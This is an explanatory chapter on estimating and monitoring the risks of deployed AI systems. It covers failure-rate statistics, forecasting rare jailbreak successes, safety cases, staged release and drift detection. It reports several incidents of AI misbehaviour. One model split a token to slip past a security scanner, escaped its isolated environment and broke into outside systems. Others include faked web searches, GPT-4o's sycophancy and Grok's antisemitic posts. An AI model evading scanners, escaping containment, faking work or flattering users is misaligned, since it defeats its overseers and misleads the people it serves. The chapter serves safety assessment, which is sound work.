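In the simplest case, a system has no failures in n independent tests, and the *rule of three* gives an upper limit of about 3/n on its true failure rate, with 95% confidence. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the refund agent's rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At 50,000 conversations a day, that rate would mean 50 wrongful payouts a day, or $10,000 if each is for the full $200.

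The 3 comes from the chance that an agent with failure rate p passes all n tests. This chance is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. When pn is 3, it is about 5%. If the agent's failure rate were above 1 in 1,000, it would have a less than 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests.

The $10,000 is an upper limit, and the real loss may be far smaller. Lowering the limit by testing alone is slow. To show that the agent makes at most one wrongful payout a day, the retailer would need 150,000 tests without a failure, which is as many as the conversations the agent handles in three days. Failures during testing raise the limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two. The rule also assumes that testers recognise every failure. If they notice only half, 3,000 tests count as only 1,500, and the limit doubles to 100 failures a day.

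A large test can miss a failure that is almost certain to happen in use. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 messages has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 10,000 tests. It has a 62% chance of appearing at least once in 96,000 messages, the number that Tay posted in its 16 hours online. In the refund agent's conversations, it would appear every two days on average.

### Why an attack breaks the arithmetic

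These calculations treat the failure rate as fixed. That is reasonable for accidents, because honest customers don't coordinate their mistakes.

Suppose an odd phrase makes the agent pay without evidence, and one honest customer in a million happens to use it. This would cost the retailer $200 every 20 days. Then someone posts the phrase online and 1% of customers copy it. The agent now makes 500 wrongful payouts a day, which cost the retailer $100,000. The rate has risen 10,000-fold although the agent hasn't changed, and no one could have predicted the rise by testing the agent on ordinary claims, however many they used.

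For an attack, it is more useful to estimate the loss before somebody stops it:

loss = copies of the trick per day × gain from each × days until the retailer stops it

The retailer can't do much about how many people copy a trick, but it controls the other two numbers. Staff who read 500 of the day's conversations would see the phrase about five times, so they would probably notice it the next day, after the retailer had lost $100,000 to $200,000. If an automatic alarm stopped the payouts within an hour, the retailer would lose about $4,000.

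### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

A pass/fail result doesn't show how likely a model is to fail. A model may refuse two dangerous requests in a test, although it would answer one of them once in 1,000 attempts and the other once in 10 million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this difference to forecast failures too rare to appear in the test. They call the chance that a given prompt produces a given failure its *elicitation probability*. An evaluator can estimate it by sending the same prompt many times, or can calculate the probability that the model assigns to a specific harmful answer.

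Most prompts in a test have tiny elicitation probabilities, and much of the danger comes from the few highest. Let Q(n) be the level that only one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that it usually follows

−log Q(n) ≈ K × n^(−k)

where K and k are constants. They estimate these from the ten highest probabilities in the test, by plotting −log(−log Q) against log n and fitting a straight line. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and record temperatures, gives a reason to expect a line. The highest values from many different distributions end up following the same few patterns, and one of these (the Gumbel distribution) has a tail that is straight on this plot.

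In this invented example, the first two rows come from a test of 1,000 prompts, and the last two are forecasts.

| One prompt in | has an elicitation probability above | −log₁₀ of that probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | 2.67 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | 1.78 |

Each number in the last column is two thirds of the one above it. The model would very probably pass all 1,000 tests, but the developer should expect that one prompt in 100,000 will work at least once in 60 attempts.

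The forecast probabilities also give the chance of at least one failure when users send n prompts once each:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This chance can approach 100% even if no single prompt works often.

#### How well the forecasts did

The main experiments tested 2024 versions of Claude with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The team, most of whom work at Anthropic, had another model write the prompts. They based each forecast on 100 to 1,000 prompts and checked it against a much larger set. For comparison, they fitted a simple bell-shaped curve (a log-normal distribution) to all the test results instead of only the highest ones. The table converts the average errors into factors, so 10 means a typical forecast was ten times too high or too low.

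| What they forecast | Extreme-value method | Simple curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | 50 | 250 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen danger level | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 prompts | 20 | 320 |

The worst-prompt forecasts were off by a factor of 50 on average, but 72% were within a factor of 10, so a minority of very bad misses must have pulled up the average. The extreme-value method was also too optimistic less often than the simple curve, in 34% of cases compared with 72%, which matters for a launch decision because underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it.

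Most of these figures concern the probability of one exact sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate but differs from the chance of a useful answer. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched each one for a telling keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether at least one prompt would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

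The method also worked without an attacker. The team wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then measured how likely each was to make the model choose a power-seeking or self-protecting answer. The forecast for the worst instructions was off by 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the test used multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently when it has real tools.

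Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same source. Attackers who change their approach after each refusal violate this assumption, so the forecasts apply best to ordinary use and to attackers who don't adapt. The forecasts can also shift with the choice of test set because they are based on only ten data points. The team could not check them at the scale of billions of prompts.

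OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, published the following year, counts failures directly, so it needs no fitted curve, but it misses the rarest ones. A developer could combine the two methods by taking prompts from real conversations and sampling each one many times.

### Risk matrices and their critics

A *risk matrix* is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. An assessor places each failure in a cell, and the cell's colour shows how urgent that failure is. Organisations like matrices because everyone in a meeting can read one.

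Tony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) shows that a risk matrix can rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose the retailer calls a failure "rare" if it happens fewer than 10 times a year and "occasional" if it happens 10 to 1,000 times. It calls a loss "serious" if it is between $1,000 and $100,000. One failure happens 9 times a year and costs $90,000 each time. Another happens 11 times a year and costs $1,100 each time. Both losses count as serious, so the matrix marks the rare failure green and the occasional one yellow, even though the rare one costs $810,000 a year and the occasional one about $12,000.

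Cox also calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten pairs of randomly chosen risks, because so many share a colour. When frequent risks tend to be mild and severe ones rare, a matrix can do worse than picking at random. The refund agent's failures follow roughly this pattern, and so do those of many AI systems. (The scores in failure mode and effects analysis have a similar weakness.)

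Cox recommended caution, not a ban. A matrix is harmless if it only displays numbers the team has already estimated. If the retailer writes "9 a year, $90,000 each" in the green cell, someone will probably notice the mistake.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

*Probabilistic risk assessment*, which engineers have long used for nuclear power stations, breaks a failure scenario into steps and estimates the probability of each. The refund agent's dangerous heater might look like this, again with invented numbers:

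- 20 customers a day, or 7,300 a year, ask whether a faulty heater is safe.
- One in 50 of these heaters is dangerous.
- The agent wrongly calls one in 20 of the dangerous heaters safe.
- Half the customers who get this answer keep using the heater.
- One in 100 of those heaters starts a fire.

Multiplying these gives about 0.037 fires a year, or one every 27 years. If each of the four probabilities could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, and the errors are independent, the result could reasonably be wrong by a factor of 9, which gives a range from one fire every 3 years to one every 250.

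Even a range this wide helps the retailer decide where to act. The retailer can't change how many heaters are dangerous, but it can have the agent pass safety questions to staff. If the agent passes on 19 out of 20 of these questions and staff give the right advice, the estimate falls to one fire in about 550 years.

Yu and colleagues favour this approach over benchmark pass rates, which usually come as a single number with no margin of error. They point out that a proper probability also has to reflect changing conditions and links between failures. For example, customers who don't mention a burning smell are more likely to get a wrong answer, and they may also be more likely to ignore the smell afterwards. Multiplying the average rates of these two failures would then underestimate the chance of a fire.

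#### Can experts supply the numbers?

The obvious objection to estimating the risk is that nobody knows the numbers, and the space shuttle is a discouraging precedent. After the Challenger disaster in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with working engineers giving the higher figures and managers the lower ones. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The engineers' estimates were close to this, but the people who decided on launches were relying on much lower ones.

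The problem is worse for AI in some ways. Aircraft engineers have decades of data on parts that change slowly, but Ziosi and colleagues describe AI as a field that changes too fast for a stable scientific consensus, though they note recent attempts to adapt methods from nuclear power and aviation. An attack may have no stable probability, because attackers choose what to do after seeing the defences.

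A company can at least check how accurate its experts are. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on expert judgement, developed a method in which the organiser asks each expert some questions that the organiser knows the answers to, then gives more weight to the experts who did well. The retailer could ask each manager for a range that they are 90% sure contains the number of heaters customers returned last year. If half of the ranges miss the true number, the managers' other estimates need much wider ranges. The retailer can also measure some steps directly instead of asking experts. For example, it can test how often the agent calls a dangerous heater safe.

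### Limits to set before launch

Under risk-management standards, an organisation decides what risk it will accept during planning, before any analysis. A team that sees its results first can easily settle on a threshold that the system already meets. The threshold should also take into account how well the alternative performs. If human staff wrongly refuse 2% of valid claims, the retailer has no good reason to demand that the agent wrongly refuse none. But the retailer should count wrongful refusals as a harm, even though it keeps the money.

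#### Permissions and spending caps

The simplest way to reduce a risk is often to give the system less power. The retailer could first let the agent recommend refunds while staff make every decision. The agent can't lose any money this way, and the retailer can learn from each disagreement with staff without running a separate test. Once the agent issues refunds itself, a limit of $50 instead of $200 would cut the loss from any trick that customers share by three quarters.

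The retailer's $100,000 daily cap on total payouts has to leave room for honest refunds. If these come to $60,000 on an ordinary day, the cap leaves at most $40,000 for payouts obtained by tricking the AI system. A crowd could also deliberately use up the cap by noon and leave honest customers waiting for staff. Smaller caps per customer and per hour make this harder.

#### Staged release

In a *staged release*, a company gives access to successively larger groups and checks the results before each expansion. The refund agent might start with 1% of customers, chosen at random because volunteers would differ from the rest. Staff can read all 500 of the resulting conversations each day. If they find no failures in two weeks, or 7,000 conversations, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about two failures a day at the next stage, with 10% of customers.

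At the 10% stage, staff can still read only 500 conversations a day. If they find no failures for another fortnight, they will have read 14,000 in total, but full release could still produce up to about 11 failures a day. The retailer can set a lower limit for failures that show up in the accounts, such as double payments, because it can check all 77,000 conversations from both stages for them. If it finds none, full release could still produce up to about two a day.

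A developer can also use the early stages to forecast the later ones. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment, so that the developer can pause before the first failure happens. This would work badly against fraudsters, who may not bother with an agent that serves 1% of customers. An assessor therefore shouldn't treat a first stage without attacks as evidence that nobody will attack once the agent serves all customers.

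#### Conditions for stopping

Before launch, the retailer should write down what would make it stop the system, who can order that at night, and what customers will use instead. Otherwise the decision will fall to people who have just announced the product and may be reluctant to withdraw it.

A stopping condition needs to allow for chance. Suppose that staff read 500 conversations a day and find an average of five wrongful refusals. A rule to pause deployment when they find 12 or more in a day would cause a false alarm about once every six months. If the true rate doubled, the daily count would probably reach 12 within a few days. If a failure could injure someone, one case should be enough to pause deployment.

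#### Not launching

Sometimes the right decision is to hold a system back, and AI developers say in advance that they may do so. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, lists conditions for halting development among the features of developers' safety policies. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards. Top management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

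"Sufficiently" leaves a lot to judgement, so it matters whether anyone ever says no to a launch. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) cites court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. These cases show that the process can delay a release, but they are weaker evidence on whether it would cancel one.

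Written policies also go out of date. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI considered its original framework, mostly written in 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. The company had run several kinds of tests, and most of the results were good. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually clear record of a launch decision that went wrong.

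Researchers call such behaviour *sycophancy*. Besides complimenting users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and some of them asked it for deeply personal advice.

The problem came from training. Developers train a chatbot partly by scoring its answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment is that together they weakened the main score, which had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI found only some cases in which memory made the problem worse.

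#### What OpenAI knew before the launch

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Fixed tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests, mostly for harm by malicious users | No specific test for sycophancy |
| Comparison with a small number of real users | They seemed to like the update |
| Experts talking to the model | Some felt that its behaviour was "slightly off" |

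OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but the pre-launch checks did not yet include this work. The expert testers did not name sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style.

OpenAI then had to choose between the numbers and the testers' unease. It launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and now says this was the wrong call.

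The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

#### Why the good results misled

The user comparison was a poor test for flattery because people tend to like being flattered. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' approval and then tested it partly by measuring users' approval, so a model that had learned to please people at their own expense would do well. The good result therefore added little to what the training score had already shown, and testing ten times as many users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

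A slower release might not have helped. If OpenAI had paused at 1% of users and looked only at their ratings, those ratings would have supported expanding to 10%.

Before deciding whether to launch, OpenAI could have spent a few days finding out what its testers had noticed. The testers could have written down the replies that bothered them, and staff could have turned these into a test and run it on the old and new versions. OpenAI had made five major updates of this type in about a year, so a week's delay would have done it little harm. Blocking a launch over any unease might stop nearly all launches, because experts who spend days with a new model will often find something slightly off. OpenAI doesn't report how many harmless updates had raised similar doubts, so it is hard to judge in hindsight whether the testers' unease alone should have stopped this one.

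Afterwards OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also committed to blocking a launch over behaviour such as deception or personality problems, even if the evidence is a tester's judgement and the user comparison looks good. It planned an extra trial for some updates, with users who volunteer to give feedback. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it promised to describe the known limitations of later updates.

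### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. According to Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the idea in 1965, and it has since spread to cars, health care and high-rise buildings. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage AI companies to write and share safety cases.

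Part of a safety case for releasing the refund agent to all customers might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Why the evidence supports the claim | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared trick costs at most $40,000 a day | The payment system rejected every test payment above the $100,000 cap | Honest refunds use up about $60,000 | On a quiet day, more of the cap is left for fraud |
| The agent wrongly refuses no more claims than staff do | Reviewers judged 1,000 decisions by each without knowing who had made them | Both handled the same mix of claims | Few claims were in a customer's second language |
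| The agent leaves safety questions to staff | It passed on all 3,000 in a test | The questions came from real customers | It could still answer one in 1,000 |

People tend to leave out the third column. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template for AI in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on test results, with no argument to connect them. Without that argument, a reader can't tell whether the tests were relevant to real attacks.

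Their main complaint is that most AI safety cases are made after the model is finished, and argue that it did nothing dangerous in tests. Aircraft makers also test engines, for example against bird strikes, but their case for safety rests mainly on choices made throughout the design process. An AI developer could similarly explain how it chose training data and methods to limit a danger, and keep the case up to date until it retires the system.

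A safety case can also become what critics call "paper safety", a document that people write to confirm what they already believe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger that destroyed it.

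The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raises a similar worry and argues that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence from the start. Another proposal is for reviewers to read a *risk case*, an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. But risk cases were first proposed as a replacement for safety cases, so rejecting them in that role doesn't show that they would be useless as a supplement. The retailer could add one with little effort by having someone spend a day arguing against the launch.

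### OpenAI's reviews between research, staff use and release

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) applies the idea well before a launch. It calls for structured safety documents before a company continues any large run of *reinforcement learning*, the stage in which a model learns from scores for what it does. OpenAI describes full safety cases as a goal, and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power when each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour.

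In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how a model moves from training to the public. A model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before each step. A detailed account in Japanese, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists what OpenAI mainly relies on at each stage:

| Stage | Where the model runs | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In isolated environments without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
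| Staff use | With access to the internet, internal messages and source code | The model's training to behave as intended, automatic filters and monitoring |
| Public release | With many kinds of users and tasks | The same training and filters, plus investigations after the fact |

The order depends on what OpenAI knows at each stage. During training, OpenAI can't yet trust the model to behave, so it limits what the model can reach. It can no longer isolate the model once employees use it for real work, and it treats this step as a large change in risk. Before employees start using the model, staff test whether it gets around security restrictions and replay past coding sessions to see how it behaves. Before a public release, they add automated attacks, review the alerts from staff use and, for the strongest models, bring in outside testers.

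OpenAI tightened these requirements after a model escaped from an internal test in July 2026 and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI says that demanding stronger evidence slows releases but gives it more confidence to go ahead. OpenAI judges whether the evidence is strong enough, under the oversight of its board committee, so the strictness of the reviews depends on the people running them.

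The retailer should also time its stopping procedure, because stopping a model can take much longer than detecting a problem. In September, a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person started checking 3 minutes later, but 日本時事新聞 reports that it took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI now has a central control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

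### Learning by release

Many AI developers defend releasing systems early to small groups and learning from what happens. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues for this from the company's own experience. Employees were trying out a model that could work alone for very long periods. They were monitoring it, and it did things that none of the existing tests had caught. In one case, it split a password-like token into pieces so that a security scanner would not recognise it.

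OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests and retrained the model to keep track of its instructions over long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it, because each step could look acceptable on its own. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

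This is good evidence that real use reveals failures that tests miss, but weaker evidence that a limited release limits the damage. During an internal test, the same model had instructions to post its results only in OpenAI's internal chat. Instead, it spent an hour finding a hole in its isolated environment and published them on a public website. That did little harm, but it shows that an experiment can harm outsiders who never agreed to take part.

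Developers can also use the prospect of learning from a release as an excuse for skipping tests. OpenAI learned from the GPT-4o update, among other things, how many people had come to rely on ChatGPT for personal advice. But it already knew that sycophancy was a risk and could have tested for it. Peter Lee's defence of Tay has the same weakness, because Microsoft could have found the "repeat after me" command without a public launch.

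Developers discover some harms too late to prevent them. OpenAI could restore the old version of GPT-4o in a day, but it couldn't undo the effects of advice that someone had already acted on. A harm that develops over months may not show up until the system has reached all its users.

Learning by release is therefore easiest to justify when the developer has already run the easy tests, would notice the failure quickly and can repair the damage. Double payments by the refund agent meet all of these conditions, so the retailer can reasonably look for the remaining causes by releasing the agent to 1% of its customers. Bad advice about heaters does not meet them all, because the retailer might first hear of it after a fire. The retailer should launch the agent only once safety questions reliably go to staff.

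## Why risks change after launch and how to monitor them

A launch assessment describes a system, its users and its surroundings at one moment, and it becomes less accurate over time. Customers will find new uses for the refund agent, attackers will change their methods, and rare failures will appear as conversations accumulate. The retailer and its suppliers will change the system, and its surroundings will change too. The retailer therefore has to keep monitoring the agent after launch and redo parts of the assessment when something important changes.

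### New uses, new attacks and more volume

People may start using a system for more serious purposes than its developer planned for. After withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI wrote that many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of even a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. Flattery could do much more harm to someone deciding whether to stop taking medication than to someone who wants a recipe. An assessor who correctly judged flattery a minor problem in early 2024 might therefore have needed to revise that judgment a year later.

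Attackers learn from defences. Binance dealt with a tampered developer tool in June 2026, but the attackers came back in September with a fake job interview and eventually got in. An assessor who finished in July could easily have recorded the June attack as a success for the defence.

Heavy use exposes failures that tests were too small to catch. OpenAI had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so a failure that harmed one user in a million each week would have harmed 500 people a week. OpenAI discovered calculator hacking, in which the model faked web searches, only after releasing GPT-5.1. At the rate OpenAI later measured in GPT-5.4, someone who read 1,000 test replies would have a 70% chance of seeing no cases of it.

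### A change to the system: Grok in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, can reply publicly when people mention it in a post on X (formerly Twitter). On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), it sometimes did this without prompting.

xAI apologised that Friday and published an explanation. It gave these times, in the Pacific time zone:

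- **7 July, about 11 pm.** xAI updated some of the code that runs before a post reaches Grok. The update unexpectedly added an old set of instructions that xAI no longer meant to use.
- **8 July, morning.** xAI noticed the replies and started investigating.
- **8 July, about 3:13 pm.** xAI switched off the bot on X, roughly 16 hours after the update.

The company experimented with the instructions to find which ones mattered, and blamed three. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was to reflect the tone and context of the user's post, and the third was to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. In a thread that already contained hate speech, Grok followed these instructions by adding more. Musk similarly said that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts".

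xAI normally tests a new model by itself and then again after connecting it to X, where the tests include red teaming and a range of simulated users. These tests apparently didn't stop the July update, which left the model unchanged. xAI reported that no other service using its models was affected. That fits a fault in the system around the model, although outsiders have only the company's word for it.

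The retailer could guard against this kind of mistake with little effort. Its software can compare the full text the model receives with the version staff approved, and alert staff if they differ. Staff can also run a few hundred fixed test claims after every change, even those that shouldn't affect the agent.

Tay and the updated Grok each ran for about 16 hours on the same network and publicly echoed users' hatred. Microsoft could have found Tay's "repeat after me" command before launch. But xAI wrote the Grok update after Grok was already in use, so the original launch assessment could not have covered it. Only a check on the update or the live bot could have caught the problem.

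xAI explained its failure much better than Microsoft did, naming the instructions responsible within four days. It was slower to act than it should have been, though. If staff noticed the replies before noon, at least three hours passed before they switched off the bot. Tay's failure was nine years old by then, and an automatic check for praise of Hitler could have paused Grok during the night.

### A change in the surroundings

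A system can also start to fail when nobody has changed it. In mid-July 2025, xAI found that its new model, Grok 4, gave bad answers when users asked for its surname. The model has no surname, so it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme from the week before. Willison (2025), who quotes xAI's explanation on a software blog, reports that the company fixed this by changing the model's instructions. If xAI had tested the same question in June, the search would not have found the meme, which did not exist yet.

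The risks of any system that looks things up can change after launch, because the documents it retrieves can change. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists these documents among the things that can shift, along with prompts, users, tools and the rules for refusing requests. For the refund agent, the change might be a manufacturer's recall of a heater, or a new returns policy that appears on the website but not in the agent's instructions.

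### NIST's survey of monitoring

Monitoring an AI system is hard, partly because people disagree about what to measure. In the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected the problems that practitioners face. They held three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33, 26 and 157 attendees from government, companies, universities and civil society. They reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and adding others that those papers cited or that attendees suggested. They then sorted the statements from the workshops and papers into six categories of monitoring. The examples in the last column apply these categories to the refund agent.

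| Category | Question | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still work as intended? | Share of refused claims that staff would have paid |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Time the payment system takes to confirm a refund |
| Human factors | Is it clear to people, and of high quality? | Whether customers understand why the agent refused |
| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | Many accounts telling nearly the same story |
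| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Whether the retailer deletes attachments on time |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it help people to flourish? | Whether people stop claiming money the retailer owes them |

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the papers, which could mean that researchers have neglected the subject.

The report's broadest finding is that no trusted standards exist for what to monitor or which tools to use. Several narrower gaps would also affect the retailer:

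- Nobody may know the right answer, as when a wrongly refused customer doesn't complain.
- Each company sees part of the picture. The model's developer doesn't see what happens to a refund, and the retailer can't see how the developer trained the model.
- Companies have little incentive to share incidents. Those that become public depend heavily on news coverage, and each incident database has its own criteria.
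- Organisations lack guidance on what to do when they detect something unusual.

The survey doesn't show how common these problems are or which monitoring methods work best. Two of the three workshops were invitation-only, and the NIST team recorded attendees' views but didn't measure how anyone monitors their systems. The survey's list of gaps is still credible, because many of the same gaps appear in both the papers and the attendees' comments.

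#### Choosing the measure first

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) builds on NIST's categories and proposes writing each requirement as a measurable limit, then continuously estimating the risk that the system violates it. The choice of measure matters, as shown by a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, in which the two sides used the same data but defined fairness differently. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The tool's developer replied that a given score meant the same risk of reoffending for both groups.

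The retailer could have the same argument about customers who write in a second language. The agent's refusals might be correct equally often for them and for everyone else, but the agent might still refuse a larger share of their valid claims. The second measure probably matters more to a customer with a valid claim. The retailer should choose its measures before seeing the results, or it may be tempted to pick the ones that make the agent look good.

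### How to watch a system in use

Monitoring depends on logs. For every conversation, the retailer should record what the customer sent, the full instructions, the model version, and each action the agent took and its result. Attendees at NIST's workshops found logging difficult when the parts of a system run in different places. The retailer's chat software, model supplier and payment system may keep separate records, so the retailer needs a shared reference number to connect them.

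#### Graders

Nobody can read 50,000 conversations a day, so developers often have another model grade the answers. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) says the most common way to monitor language-model applications for change is to measure the quality of their outputs, often with such a grader. In a January 2026 guide to testing agents, Anthropic recommends checking graders closely against human experts and letting the graders answer "Unknown" when they lack information.

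The grader can also change, because its supplier may update it without telling anyone. The retailer's scores will then rise or fall even though the refund agent is the same. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes having the grader rescore, at regular intervals, a fixed set of cases that people have already labelled. If its scores on these cases move away from the human labels, the grader must have changed. Another procedure that the paper tested raised alarms on 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed.

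The retailer could use 300 old claims for this. The check would miss a change that affects only types of claim not among the 300, so staff should add new types as they appear.

The retailer should review some conversations chosen at random and others that a grader or a customer flagged, and it should count the two groups separately. Flagged conversations contain more failures, so they are useful for finding out what is going wrong, but the retailer can estimate how common a failure is only from the random ones.

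#### Summaries of use

A developer can look for new uses without having staff read private conversations. With Anthropic's tool Clio, a model summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details, and software groups similar summaries. Staff see descriptions only of groups large enough to hide individuals. They might learn, for example, that 2% of the refund agent's customers now ask it which heater to buy.

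Researchers at Anthropic acknowledge that Clio can't show for certain what a user intended. They also describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. If the retailer hides every group with fewer than 100 conversations, it protects customers with unusual problems but also hides a gang of 20 fraudsters, so it needs a separate check for fraud.

#### Complaints

Complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. In February 2025, users of X found a line in Grok's instructions that told it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that xAI blamed an employee and removed the line after people pointed it out. Users could find the line because xAI had made the instructions public, whereas a customer of the retailer, who can't see the agent's instructions, could only guess why it had refused a claim.

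A fall in complaints is weak evidence that a system has improved. According to Anthropic's guide, user feedback is sparse and mostly concerns severe problems. Participants in NIST's workshops said that most users ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Users are also unlikely to report failures that please them. Few would complain about a refund they weren't owed, and many of GPT-4o's users liked its flattery.

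#### Whole sessions

Some harm is visible only across several actions. Suppose a customer claims a $190 refund in each of five conversations. Every refund is under the $200 limit, and the $950 total appears only if someone looks at the whole account.

OpenAI built a session monitor for its long-running model. When the monitor pauses the work, it alerts the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious, then adjusted it to interrupt people less often.

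### Telling a real change from ordinary variation

Suppose the refund agent makes an average of 2,000 refunds a day. If customers make their claims independently, the standard deviation of the daily count is about 45, the square root of the average, and about two thirds of days fall within 45 refunds of the average. If a new trick causes 500 extra refunds in a day, the increase is 11 times the standard deviation, and anyone looking at the count will see it.

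Fifty extra refunds a day would be much harder to notice. The count is at least 50 above average on about one ordinary day in eight, so one such day is little evidence of a problem. Over 30 days, however, the retailer would expect 60,000 refunds, give or take about 245, and the extra 1,500 would be six times that usual variation. By then the trick could have cost up to $300,000, so the retailer needs a method that detects the increase sooner.

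#### The cumulative sum

The statistician E. S. Page published such a method in 1954, and factories use it to notice when a machine slowly goes out of adjustment. It adds up the daily excess and never lets the total fall below zero:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k)

Here xₜ is the number of refunds on day t, μ is the normal number, and k is a small allowance for random variation. An alarm goes off when the total C exceeds a limit h. The usual choice for k is half the increase that one wants to detect. To detect an increase of about one standard deviation, the retailer can set k to 22 and h to five standard deviations, or 225. Each day it adds the number of refunds above 2,022 or subtracts the number below. In this invented example, the trick begins on day 1 and adds an average of about 50 refunds a day:

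| Day | Refunds | Compared with 2,022 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,060 | +38 | 38 |
| 2 | 1,990 | −32 | 6 |
| 3 | 2,095 | +73 | 79 |
| 4 | 2,040 | +18 | 97 |
| 5 | 2,075 | +53 | 150 |
| 6 | 2,010 | −12 | 138 |
| 7 | 2,085 | +63 | 201 |
| 8 | 2,030 | +8 | 209 |
| 9 | 2,070 | +48 | 257 |

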